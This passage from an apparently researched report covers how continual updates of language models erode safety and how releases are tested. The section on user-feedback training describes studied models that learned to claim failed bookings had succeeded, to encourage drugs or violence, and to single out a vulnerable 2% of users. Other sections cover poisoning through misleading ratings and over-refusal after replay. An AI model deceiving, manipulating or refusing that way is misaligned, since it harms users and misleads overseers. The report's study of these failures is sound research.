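Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) give a reason for such caution in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. After training on multiple-choice questions, some of their models answered safety questions with a single letter, and Llama Guard, a widely used automatic judge, marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. Guo and colleagues also used Llama Guard and trained partly on multiple-choice questions.

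Vishnubhotla and colleagues found less lasting damage. Their models generally gave more harmful answers during the first two passes through harmless data, then fewer. By the fifth pass, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as they had been before fine-tuning, and only the smallest model was less safe on average. However, the study tested one round of fine-tuning, not a series of updates.

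All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends to cause less forgetting, so it may also weaken refusals less, but a company would have to test this in its own update process.

### Protecting refusals

The simplest defence is to include some safety prompts in every update, as in replay and distillation. Alssum and colleagues stored 250 safety prompts and trained the model to reproduce its earlier outputs on them while it learned maths. The model then complied with 0.5% of harmful requests, compared with 66.0% without this defence, and solved 22.0% of maths problems, compared with 24.8%. With elastic weight consolidation instead, it complied with 44.8% of harmful requests.

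Ruellan and Benavides-Prado separately tested two ways of using the stored prompts. In replay, the model learned to refuse 350 harmful prompts and answer 150 harmless ones helpfully. In distillation, it learned to match the original model's outputs on the same 500 prompts. The table averages results from three of the six task orders. Its harmless requests are hard cases that resemble dangerous ones.

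| | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No protection | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

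Replay made Mistral much safer but also made it refuse two thirds of the difficult harmless requests. Distillation kept each model close to its original behavior, which helps only if that behavior was good. Scores on code, summaries and science questions were similar with every method, so tests of the new tasks would not have revealed that some models had stopped refusing harmful requests or that others were refusing too many harmless ones.

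Guo and colleagues find the directions in the adapter's weights that matter most for safety, remove most of the new gradient along those directions, and penalise changes to the outputs on safety prompts. After each update, they test the model on 200 harmful requests, and if the refusal rate has fallen more than 5% below the original model's, they run 200 steps of repair training. The safety score was still 81.6 after five updates, compared with 50.9 for ordinary training with 10% safety data mixed in.

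### When a narrow fault spreads

Emergent misalignment is broad misconduct that appears after training on a narrow fault. For example, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trains a model on subtly risky financial advice, such as investing an emergency fund in volatile assets, then asks it 56 open-ended questions to see whether it misbehaves more generally. One explanation is that the model learns to act like a bad character, not just one bad habit.

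The rate of misconduct depends heavily on details of the data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on a selected 5% of a set of bad examples led to misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, compared with only 20% for a different 5%. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports a large effect from changing the format of the prompts but not their content.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure misalignment almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again after each repair. Known defences are also incomplete. In a comparison described in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, none of the training methods, which included a KL penalty and added safe data, kept the narrow behaviour while fully preventing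 the broad one.

Training on user data could plausibly cause the same effect, for instance if rewarding the code that programmers accept reinforces security holes they haven't noticed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers have produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning as well as with supervised examples, and even with harmless data. But there seems to be no published test on real user feedback, where faulty examples are mixed with many sound ones. The closest evidence comes from experiments with simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues found that harmful behavior learned in one kind of conversation often carried over to other kinds.

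### Manipulating the users on whom it works

Williams and colleagues imitated a deployment loop. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct talk to users simulated by language models, trained it on those users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and then had it talk to more users.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence approved of encouragement, so the model learned to encourage them. In another setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see the tool's output, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded.

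The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy setting reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement while still giving the others sensible advice. It identified them from details about their character, and still targeted them when those details did not describe them as gullible.

Targeting emerges because it earns the highest average reward. Suppose 2% of users give +1 for harmful encouragement and −1 for sensible advice, and the other 98% do the reverse. A model that always encourages averages −0.96, and one that always gives sensible advice averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. A model that can tell the groups apart and gives each the answer it prefers averages 1.00. The gain over always giving sensible advice is only 0.04, but the reward doesn't penalize targeting, since the harmful answers go only to people who like them.

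The behaviour was also hard to remove. Even when standard safety data made up 75% of the training set, the model still learned to encourage harmful acts. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini screen the training conversations for harmful answers in four ways: using a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, or the rejected answers as negative examples. Screening often reduced the harm, but none of the four methods was clearly best. In the booking setting, screening stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking. A filter removes the cases it recognises, and training can then reinforce the borderline ones that pass.

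Standard tests did not detect most of the problem. Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't change, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, they were no different from the original model's scores. The added safety data even improved the scores. Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either, because the reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

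These results are limited because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they call one of their four settings unrealistic. They did find similar effects in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. GPT-4o's sycophantic update shows that approval from real users can also reward harmful validation, but it isn't evidence that a model will single out a vulnerable minority of users.

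Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder for a model to target, because it usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. This supports Meta's decision to keep ordinary users' ratings out of reinforcement learning.

### Misleading feedback

Some users will give false feedback on purpose. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker able to write training examples could make a model mention a chosen subject favourably or unfavourably by corrupting 1% to 5% of a preference data set. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker with only an ordinary account, who can write prompts and rate the model's answers.

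One experiment trained a model on 2,000 ratings, a tenth of which were misleading. The model then chose false statements about an invented animal on as many as 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%, while its score on a general knowledge test barely changed. The number of misleading ratings mattered more than their share, so a company can't count on heavy traffic to dilute an attack. With 100 misleading ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% before training.

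The attack was weaker when the model wrote its own answers. False facts rarely appeared unless there were very many misleading ratings, and even 5,000 misleading ratings out of 10,000 produced the false claim in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to encourage, presumably because the model could already write it, and appeared in 60% of solutions. The effect was also much smaller with a second training method. The main results come from one model with 7 billion parameters.

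Hillel and colleagues call for better auditing and filtering but test no defence. Removing near-duplicate prompts and capping the number of ratings from each account, much as Meta caps each character's share of its data, should make an attack harder, though someone with many accounts could still get around the cap. Replaying safety prompts protects refusals even when some of the new data are harmful. In tests by Alssum and colleagues, compliance with harmful requests stayed below 5% with 30% harmful examples in the maths data. But replaying safety prompts does not stop a model from learning a false claim about the stock market.

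### Private details

A model can memorise text from its training data and repeat it to someone else. Hillel and colleagues note that earlier researchers have recovered training data from language models. Conversations are a risky source of training data because people paste contracts, medical results and passwords into them. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers doesn't avoid the problem, since those answers may repeat what the user wrote.

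Deleting a conversation from the logs doesn't remove what the model has already learned from it. The best defence is to filter out private details before training, as Meta does, and to limit how often the system reuses each conversation. A company can also train with differential privacy, which limits each person's effect on the weights by capping their contribution and adding random noise. The cap also limits how much a hostile user can change the model, but the noise usually makes the model less accurate and makes rare requests harder to learn. Replay, which retrains the model on stored examples, makes privacy harder to protect unless the company writes the stored prompts itself.

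### Keeping earlier preferences

A company may also want each update to preserve what the model has learned about people's preferences. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LifeAlign*, a paper from the AAAI 2026 conference, trained Qwen2.5-7B on six sets of preferences in a row, covering instruction following, helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. Each example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. Let r measure how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer, and let σ(r) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ). The usual loss is −log σ(r). Their method uses

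−(1 − σ(r))² · log σ(r).

The added factor is 0.91 at r = −3, 0.25 at r = 0 and 0.002 at r = 3, so training concentrates on preferences the model has not yet learned and gives almost no weight to those it has. The method also replays some old examples. After each task, it discards the weakest components of the adapter's change and halves the part that lies along the directions of earlier updates.

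A language model judged the answers. With this method, scores on earlier tasks rose by an average of 1.3 points as training continued. They fell by 6.7 points with replay alone and by 9.2 with no protection. The final average was 57.4, about the same as the 57.0 reached by training on all six sets at once. When the researchers started from Mistral-7B, scores on earlier tasks fell by 1.7 points.

Li and colleagues have not yet tried the method in a live product. For privacy reasons, they also want a version that stores no old examples. If a model had learned to flatter users, the method would preserve that habit as well as it preserves good preferences.

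### Which safety tests to repeat

A company has to run an updated model on real prompts to check whether it is safe, because measurements of the model's internals can be misleading. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested one such measure, the internal direction associated with refusing. In Mistral, distillation preserved this direction almost perfectly, yet the model still complied with 46.7% of harmful requests. Replay changed the direction far more but cut compliance to 1.0%.

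The basic tests take little time. Guo and colleagues needed about 4.8 minutes per update to run their 200 harmful requests through a 7-billion-parameter model on two GPUs. The other times below assume the same speed per answer.

| Test | Size | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 200 answers | 5 minutes |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | 750 answers | 18 minutes |
| Open-ended questions for broad misconduct, short version | 56 questions, 10 answers each | 13 minutes |
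| The same questions, full version | 56 questions, 1,000 answers each | 22 hours |

The three short tests should be run on every candidate, since they fit into even a five-hour cycle. The full set of open-ended questions fits into a weekly cycle. People should also read a sample of the answers, because an automatic judge can misclassify nonsensical answers as dangerous.

As with STABLE's gate, small losses can add up unnoticed, so engineers should compare each candidate with the original model as well as the previous version. If the refusal rate is 95%, a test of 200 requests has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a loss of one point per update would go unnoticed. The total loss relative to the original model would pass a 5% limit after about five updates.

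Tests for manipulation need to use recent conversations because the fixed benchmarks did not detect it. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 500 conversations will include only about ten with vulnerable users. Engineers can instead take one request, change only what it reveals about the user, and compare the model's answers. This test is quick enough to run on every update, but someone has to guess which details about the user matter.

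Tests that depend on people or on elapsed time don't fit a weekly update cycle. Experts may need weeks to find new ways around a model's refusals, and a month-long study of how users fare will span about four versions. A company can run these tests on selected checkpoints and limit how much later versions can differ from the last one that passed. If a slow test finds a fault, users will already have been exposed to it, and the company will have to check every version since the fault first appeared.

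## Deciding whether a new version may replace the current one

A new version that passes its safety tests can still be worse than the current one at ordinary work. Companies usually check for this in stages, giving the new version to more people only after it has done well with fewer. A deployment checklist from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, includes tests that can't affect the live product, a way to move traffic to the new model all at once or gradually, and at least one way to roll back.

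### The stages of a release

Offline tests run the candidate on stored prompts and score its answers. They are quick, repeatable and harmless to users, but they miss problems that the prompts don't cover. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to its coding tool, Claude Code, that limited how much the model wrote between actions. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, engineers later ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and they removed the instruction on 20 April. The model's weights had not changed, but a narrow set of tests can also miss a bad weight update.

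In shadow deployment, the system sends the new version a copy of each live request but shows users only the current version's answer. A post on the blog tianpan.co (2026) recommends this because real traffic includes unusual requests that no stored test contains. According to *Deployment Strategies*, shadow deployment roughly doubles the computing cost and produces no user feedback on the new version. In a chat, the two versions can be compared fairly for only one turn, because the user's next message responds to the current version's answer. A new version of a coding agent also needs its own copy of the user's files, since the two versions can't both edit the originals.

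A canary release gives the candidate to a small share of real users for a limited time. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a fault makes 20% of the new version's requests fail, but only 1% of all requests fail because that version receives 5% of traffic. Engineers should compare the canary with the rest of the traffic over the same hours, because a before-and-after comparison would mix the update's effect with everything else that changed. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* explains that 1% of users is enough to reveal a fivefold rise in crashes or an extra 200 milliseconds of delay, but not a subtle change. A canary would therefore probably catch frequent broken tool calls but miss slightly worse code.

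An A/B test measures these smaller differences by including more people and running longer. If the candidate does well, the company releases it to everyone and keeps monitoring it, because some faults appear only in rare conditions. In March 2026, Anthropic released a change with a bug that affected only Claude Code sessions left idle for more than an hour. After the idle period, the model kept losing its earlier reasoning for the rest of the session. The bug got past code reviews and several kinds of automated test, and engineers took over a week to find the cause. Other changes were affecting different users at the same time, so users' complaints at first looked like normal variation.

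The last resort is a rollback, which is quick only if the old weights are ready to load and still work with the surrounding software. A rollback can't undo what the candidate has already done, such as adding faulty code to someone's project.

### Regressions behind a steady average

Most offline tests produce an average score, which can stay the same while many individual answers get worse. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls a change from a right answer to a wrong one a negative flip. The change in accuracy is the share of items that flip from wrong to right minus the share that flip from right to wrong. If each share is 8%, accuracy doesn't change, but about one request in twelve no longer works for users.

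Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, compared three OpenAI models question by question. They asked each model 900 questions, 50 times per question, and counted a question as reliably better or worse if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant.

| Upgrade | Test | Change in average, in points | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
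|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Olympiad maths | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Olympiad maths | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every upgrade made the model reliably worse at some questions, even where the average score rose by 7 points. Chance doesn't explain this, because the same procedure found almost no reliable changes when the researchers shuffled the answers between versions. But they chose tests with many questions that the models answered correctly only some of the time, so the share of questions affected would probably be smaller on easier tests.

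Whether a change counts as a regression also depends on who or what uses the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 at following instructions under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points below under looser scoring that ignores small formatting differences. Such differences may break a program that reads the model's output, but a person may not notice them.

Small updates need this kind of check as much as large ones. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips, where a correct answer becomes wrong, when the new model's overall gain was smaller. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 on 2,000 questions in four subjects. The average rose by 1.6 points, but performance in physics got worse. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, the average rose by 2.8 points, but performance in law got worse. Engineers can't easily predict which items will suffer. *No Universal Signal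 Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no warning sign that worked for every update it studied, so engineers have to run both versions and compare the answers.

Running each version once is an unreliable way to compare them on individual questions, because a model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. In Cacioli's test of the Llama models, a single run missed 42% of the questions whose success rate had reliably changed, and 25% of the changes it flagged were not reliable. When Xu and Wu drew one run per model at random, only 87 of 202 reliable regressions appeared as a change from right to wrong. Engineers should therefore run the most important prompts several times.

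### Why both versions should answer the same questions

Running both versions on the same questions also gives a more precise estimate of the overall difference. Suppose each version answers about 80% of 2,000 questions correctly. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 2000), or 0.9 points for each version. If the versions answer separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between them is

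√(0.9² + 0.9²) ≈ 1.3 points.

Part of that error comes from one version happening to receive harder questions. If both answer the same 2,000 questions, difficulty affects them equally and largely cancels out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends a paired analysis wherever possible. For each question, the engineer records d = +1 if only the candidate is right, −1 if only the incumbent is right, and 0 otherwise. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard error of the average difference as

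SD(d) / √N,

where SD(d) is the standard deviation of those differences and N is the number of questions. If the versions differ in correctness on 5% of the questions, the standard deviation is about √0.05, and the standard error is √(0.05 / 2000) = 0.5 points.

Now suppose 58 answers have turned from right to wrong and 42 from wrong to right. The candidate loses a net 16 questions, or 0.8 points. Dividing by the standard error gives z = 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, short of the usual threshold of 1.96, so the test is inconclusive. With separate question sets, the same loss would give z = 0.6.

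If the comparison is inconclusive, the candidate may still be worse than the current version. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 0.2. A company willing to accept a loss of 2 points could release the candidate, while one that accepts at most 1 point needs more data. An 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 0.8 points would require about 6,100 questions if both versions answer the same ones, or about 39,000 per version if they answer different ones.

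These figures assume that the questions are independent. If a test contains ten rewordings of each question, the model tends to get all ten right or all ten wrong, so they provide less evidence than ten unrelated questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling each question together with its rewordings. It cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the software in the example reported half the true standard error, z would double to 3.2, making an inconclusive loss look conclusive.

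### Testing until the answer is convenient

An engineer who gets an inconclusive or disappointing result may run the test again. Suppose a bad candidate has a 10% chance of passing each test by luck. If the engineer tests it on up to five fresh sets of questions and stops when it passes, its chance of passing rises to 41%.

Repeatedly checking a live A/B test, and stopping at the first significant result, makes a false alarm more likely. A conventional test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in one of every twenty comparisons between equally good versions, if engineers fix the sample size in advance and check the result once. If they check five times at even intervals and stop at the first significant result, the rate is about 14%. Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, simulated 10,000 tests of identical versions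 at Adobe. With continual checking, the false-alarm rate climbed towards 100% as the tests ran on.

Anytime-valid methods allow engineers to look whenever they like. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) introduced such a method for A/B tests. A related tool, the confidence sequence, replaces a single confidence interval with an interval Cₙ after every observation n, chosen so that

P( the true value lies in Cₙ for every n ) ≥ 95%.

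Since all the intervals are correct together at least 95% of the time, stopping early or late doesn't raise the error rate.

An engineer can check the results after every question by treating the test as a betting game. The engineer starts with an imaginary stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.2 each time only the candidate is wrong, and multiplies it by 0.8 each time only the incumbent is wrong. If the candidate is no worse than the incumbent, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20 (Ville's inequality). The engineer can therefore reject the candidate if the stake reaches 20. After the 58 losses and 42 gains in the example, the stake is 1.2⁵⁸ × 0.8⁴² ≈ 3.3, so the test should continue. If the same proportions persisted, the stake would reach 20 after about 250 such disagreements, or 5,000 questions.

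Anytime-valid tests allow repeated checking but usually need more data. Maharaj and colleagues needed two to three times as many observations as a fixed test of ideal size. However, choosing that size requires knowing how big the effect will be. When the true effect is larger than expected, an anytime-valid test can finish sooner than a fixed one. Of 2,089 real A/B tests, 15% were significant when checked continually with a conventional test but not with the anytime-valid method. Some of these were probably false alarms, and others may have been real effects that needed more data.

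### DISCERN

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, September 2026) combines paired comparison with anytime-valid testing in a method called DISCERN. The current version and the candidate process the same live traffic, and the method is designed to determine whether the candidate is worse with as few human checks of answers as possible.

Checking an answer is unnecessary when both versions give the same one, because they are then both right or both wrong. Let Δ be the candidate's loss of accuracy and ρ the share of requests on which the versions give different answers. Then

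|Δ| ≤ ρ.

If the current version and the candidate disagree on 0.8% of requests, the candidate can be at most 0.8 percentage points less accurate. The company chooses a tolerance ε, such as 1 point, and DISCERN maintains a confidence sequence for the disagreement rate ρ. It classifies the update as safe as soon as the upper limit falls below ε, and nobody has to check any answers.

If the versions disagree too often for that, the system picks some of the disagreements at random and asks a person for the correct answer, called a label. Let D be +1 if only the candidate is wrong, −1 if only the incumbent is wrong, and 0 if both are wrong. If the system labels a disagreement with probability π, it records

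Z = D / π

for each one it labels and zero for every other request. With π = 1/4, each labelled disagreement counts four times, to stand in for those that nobody checked. The average of Z over all requests is therefore an unbiased estimate of Δ, and DISCERN builds a second confidence sequence around it. It declares the candidate safe when the upper limit falls below ε, and a regression when the lower limit rises above zero. A candidate that is 0.5 points worse fits both descriptions if the tolerance is 1 point, so the verdict depends on which limit crosses its threshold first.

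The system can use an AI judge to pick out suspicious disagreements and sample them for labeling more often. A bad judge wastes labels but doesn't invalidate the result, because the weights correct for how often the system chose each kind of request. This works only if the system sets each request's sampling probability, π, before it knows how the answer turned out. A company therefore must not use user complaints about answers to choose which ones to label.

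DISCERN can also give a separate verdict for each slice of traffic, such as a language or a type of document. The company divides its permitted error probability among the slices. With eight slices and a total of 4%, each gets 0.5%, and the probability that all eight verdicts are correct is at least 96%. An update might be judged safe in English but worse in German. Verdicts take longer for rare slices, and the method can't detect a regression in a group that nobody has defined as a slice.

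### How many labels DISCERN needs

The number of labels depends on how one-sided the disagreements are. If the versions disagree on 5% of requests and the candidate is 1 point worse overall, it loses about 60% of the disagreements and wins 40%, an imbalance of ε/ρ = 20 percentage points. Detecting an imbalance of that size takes a number of labels proportional to one over its square, so the cost grows as

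ρ² / ε².

Someone who labels requests at random, without first checking where the versions disagree, finds one disagreement per 1/ρ labels on average. The number of labels needed then grows as ρ/ε². When ρ is 5%, this is 20 times as many as labelling only the disagreements would take.

Balachandran also proves that no method can do fundamentally better. In the hardest case, with an error probability δ, any method needs on average at least

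(ρ² / 4ε²) · log( 1 / 2.4δ )

labels to certify a harmless update. For ρ = 5%, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this is about 13, compared with 265 for a method that can't see the disagreements. DISCERN matches the lower bound only in how it grows, up to logarithmic factors, and in practice it needs many more labels than the minimum.

### The experiments with DISCERN

Balachandran replayed more than 14,000 streams of data through 785 pairs of old and new models. Most of the models were classifiers of text, documents or images. The harmless updates included retraining with a new random seed and storing the weights less precisely, and the harmful ones included training on corrupted labels. All the data came labelled with correct answers, so Balachandran could check each verdict.

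The confidence sequence excluded the true difference in one of the 4,290 streams in the main set, while the method allows this in up to 5% of streams. Within 5,000 requests, DISCERN detected 651 of the 660 regressions of at least 2 points, typically after about 960 requests. It raised no alarm in the 2,406 streams where the candidate was no worse.

With a tolerance of 1 point, 56% of the 1,672 audits of acceptable updates needed no labels. In an earlier pilot with a tolerance of 2 points, 98.2% needed none. Among updates with more than 1% disagreement, the median was 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling every request. In a separate comparison, DISCERN needed a median of 70 labels, while a method that used the same judge but didn't restrict itself to disagreements needed about 1,950. Most of the reduction in labelling therefore came from ignoring agreements rather than from how DISCERN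 chose among the disagreements.

Many of these updates were much smaller than a round of training on user feedback. For the harmless types, the old and new versions typically disagreed on less than 0.1% of requests. A test closer to feedback training used 70 LoRA updates to language models that classified film reviews or news articles and had up to 1.4 billion parameters. Some pairs of versions disagreed on up to 31% of inputs, but DISCERN still detected about 92% of the larger regressions and raised no false alarms.

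The guarantee also assumes traffic stays the same during the test. When Balachandran simulated sudden bursts of different traffic, the confidence sequence missed the running average of the true difference in 15.9% of streams. Restarting the sequence every 2,000 requests reduced the miss rate to 6.5%, counted per window between restarts rather than per stream.

For generative models, the main obstacle is that two versions rarely write identical text. If almost every pair of answers counts as a disagreement, ρ is close to 1 and the method saves almost nothing. Balachandran's theory also excludes chat quality scored by a judge. A company can still use DISCERN where the output reduces to a decision with a correct answer, such as whether to refuse a request or which tool to call. There it is a good addition to shadow deployment, which already runs both versions. As with STABLE's gate, though,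 each update judged safe can still cause a small loss.

### The limits of A/B tests

A/B tests can measure what DISCERN can't, including whether people prefer the candidate's style or finish their work sooner. But detecting small effects takes many observations. Suppose 10% of coding sessions contain a message expressing dissatisfaction, and the candidate reduces that share to 9.7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, the company needs about 157,000 sessions for each version.

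A fast update cycle leaves little time to collect results from live users. Google notes that a team releasing daily can't run week-long canary tests one at a time, and advises against running several at once because they may interfere with each other. A five-hour test covers only part of the day, so it may include office workers in Europe and almost nobody in California. A company can run longer A/B tests on selected versions, as it can with slow safety tests.

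People may also react to the change itself. They might use a new version more often out of curiosity, or dislike it until they get used to it. Both reactions fade, but a company that replaces each version within a week may measure only these reactions. It can keep a small group of users on an old version for a few months and compare their behaviour with everyone else's, although that group misses any improvements.

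An A/B test also assumes that one user's version doesn't affect another user's results. Two programmers on the same project can break this assumption if one deletes code that the other's assistant wrote. Assigning whole teams or companies to a version helps, but leaves fewer independent groups to compare.

Training on data from both groups in an A/B test creates a less visible connection between them. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) analyses an experiment on a recommendation system with millions of users. A new algorithm showed some users more newly published content, while the others kept the old algorithm. Users on the old algorithm also began to consume more newly published content, because that algorithm was learning from both groups' data.

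When two algorithms share data during a test, the worse one can appear to win. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) compares an algorithm that always picks the option with the best record so far with one that sometimes tries others. Alone, the first can get stuck on a poor option. When they share data, it learns from the second's experiments without losing reward on its own, so it scores higher in the test even though the second would do better alone. Li and colleagues suggest gradually giving the apparent winner more traffic. If overall results get worse, the apparent winner is probably the worse algorithm.

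The problem arises when a company compares two ways of training over many updates, but not when it compares two fixed checkpoints for a few hours, since neither checkpoint learns during the test. Training each version only on its own users' data prevents either from learning from the other's users, but it leaves both with less data and may harm one more than the other. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) instead estimates how likely each example is to have come from each group and weights the training data accordingly.

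A test doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. Users' approval in an A/B test helped persuade OpenAI to release its sycophantic GPT-4o update. An average can also hide harm to a minority of users. According to a statement by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, cited by Xu and Wu, the team focused on average and median usage before launching GPT-5.6 Sol and missed cases where usage was substantially higher. A company should therefore look at the worst-affected users as well as the average, and include some measures that aren't part of the model's reward. If it trains on whether edits survive, for example, it could have programmers review a random sample of those edits for bugs before releasing the candidate to everyone.

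## Checking that an update changed only what it was meant to change

Most updates have a stated aim, such as better answers to medical questions. If the updated model also changes its answers about law, its average score may not show it. DISCERN can approve an update without labels when the old and new versions rarely disagree, but a successful update makes them disagree on the answers it was meant to change. Usama and Qadir therefore count only the disagreements that the update was not meant to cause.

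### Declaring the scope before training

The developer first declares which inputs the update should affect. Usama and Qadir call this set of inputs a declared change envelope. It can be a rule (every question filed under medicine), a description in words that a fixed judge model applies to each request, or a score with a cut-off. After training, both versions answer the same traffic, and three quantities describe the result:

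- **Mass (m):** the share of traffic that falls inside the declared scope.
- **Leakage (λ):** the share of requests outside the scope on which the two versions make different decisions.
- **Containment (κ):** the share of all changed decisions that fall inside the scope.

A decision is an output that a program can compare, such as the model's choice in a multiple-choice question. Measuring leakage doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a company can do it on ordinary live requests.

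The developer has to fix the scope before training, because they could otherwise define it to include whatever changed and report no leakage. To prove they haven't changed the scope since, they publish a hash of the declaration, a short code that no longer matches the text if anyone edits it. Leakage is also zero when the scope includes all traffic, so the developer has to report the scope's mass, the share of traffic it covers, as well. If the scope covers 90% of traffic, a guarantee about the other 10% is of little use.

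### How far a medical update spread

Usama and Qadir built their test traffic from 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions in eleven domains, including medicine, law, science and news. They trained 256 variants of their updates on six models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using LoRA, full fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other methods.

In one update, Qwen2.5-7B learned from 2,000 medical questions through a rank-16 LoRA adapter. The declared scope was medical questions, which made up 18.4% of the traffic. The update changed 22.1% of decisions inside the scope and 9.9% outside it. As a share of all traffic, that is

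0.184 × 22.1% + 0.816 × 9.9% = 4.1% + 8.1% ≈ 12.1%.

Only a third of the changes were where the developer wanted them. Even if the update had made only the intended changes, the developer could not have used DISCERN to approve it without labels at a tolerance of 1 point, because those changes affect 4.1% of traffic.

Average scores hid the leakage into non-medical answers. Accuracy rose by 2.2 points on medical questions and 1.1 points on the others, but 7.7% of the non-medical answers switched between right and wrong. That works out at about 4.4% that improved and 3.3% that got worse. Another 2.2% changed from one wrong answer to another.

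A company that cares only about accuracy might welcome this update. The researchers count helpful changes as leakage too, because they want to show where an update changed the model's behavior rather than whether it helped. This matters to a law firm that has already checked how the old version handles its questions and doesn't want to check again.

Two other updates failed more visibly. One taught Qwen2.5-7B an invented policy of filing news stories about science and technology under Business. The model learned the policy but also changed 21.8% of its decisions outside news classification. Business was always option C in the training data, and more than 80% of the out-of-scope changes were to option C, so the model had partly learned to favor that letter. Shuffling the options during training reduced the out-of-scope changes to 7.9% of decisions, and the model still learned the policy.

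The other update taught the model 400 false facts. Every training answer was one the model would previously have rejected, so it learned to avoid the answers it would previously have given, on every subject. The update changed 98.1% of out-of-scope decisions, and accuracy on them fell to 7.6%, below the 28.6% expected from guessing.

The researchers also found leakage in ten publicly available fine-tuned models that they hadn't trained themselves. These models' decisions differed from those of their base models on 6% to 14% of the questions, while average accuracy changed by at most 1.7 points. For one model, adapted to Russian, 14.1% of decisions on English questions changed.

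### Which decisions change

Leakage mostly affects questions on which the incumbent was nearly undecided. After the medical and legal updates, at least half of these near-ties changed, compared with at most 0.4% of the most confident decisions. A short trial run of the training usually predicted well which out-of-scope decisions would change, while similarity to the training data barely helped. But to reduce leakage to 5% by adding the riskiest requests to the declared scope, the developer would have had to declare 19% to 40% of all traffic.

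A simple inequality explains why near-ties are vulnerable. Let g be the gap between the incumbent's probabilities for its first and second choices. A decision can change only if

KL(p_old, p_new) ≥ g² / 2,

where p_old and p_new are the two versions' probabilities for that question. If the incumbent gives its top two options 60% and 40%, the gap is 0.2, and a divergence of 0.02 may be enough to change the decision. If it gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence has to be at least 0.32.

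Across the 256 variants, average KL divergence on out-of-scope questions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with leakage. This supports measuring divergence on the requests that a company wants to protect, rather than on the new task, as *RL's Razor* does. The average is not sufficient on its own, because at the same average divergence, reinforcement learning and training on preferences changed only about 60% as many decisions as supervised training.

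A company can use the inequality for a pre-release check that takes little compute. It runs both versions of the model on stored prompts and calculates the share on which the divergence is large enough to permit a change. This share was below 10% for 99 variants. When Usama and Qadir tested those variants on separate questions, 93 of them leaked less than 5%.

### What the usual remedies achieved

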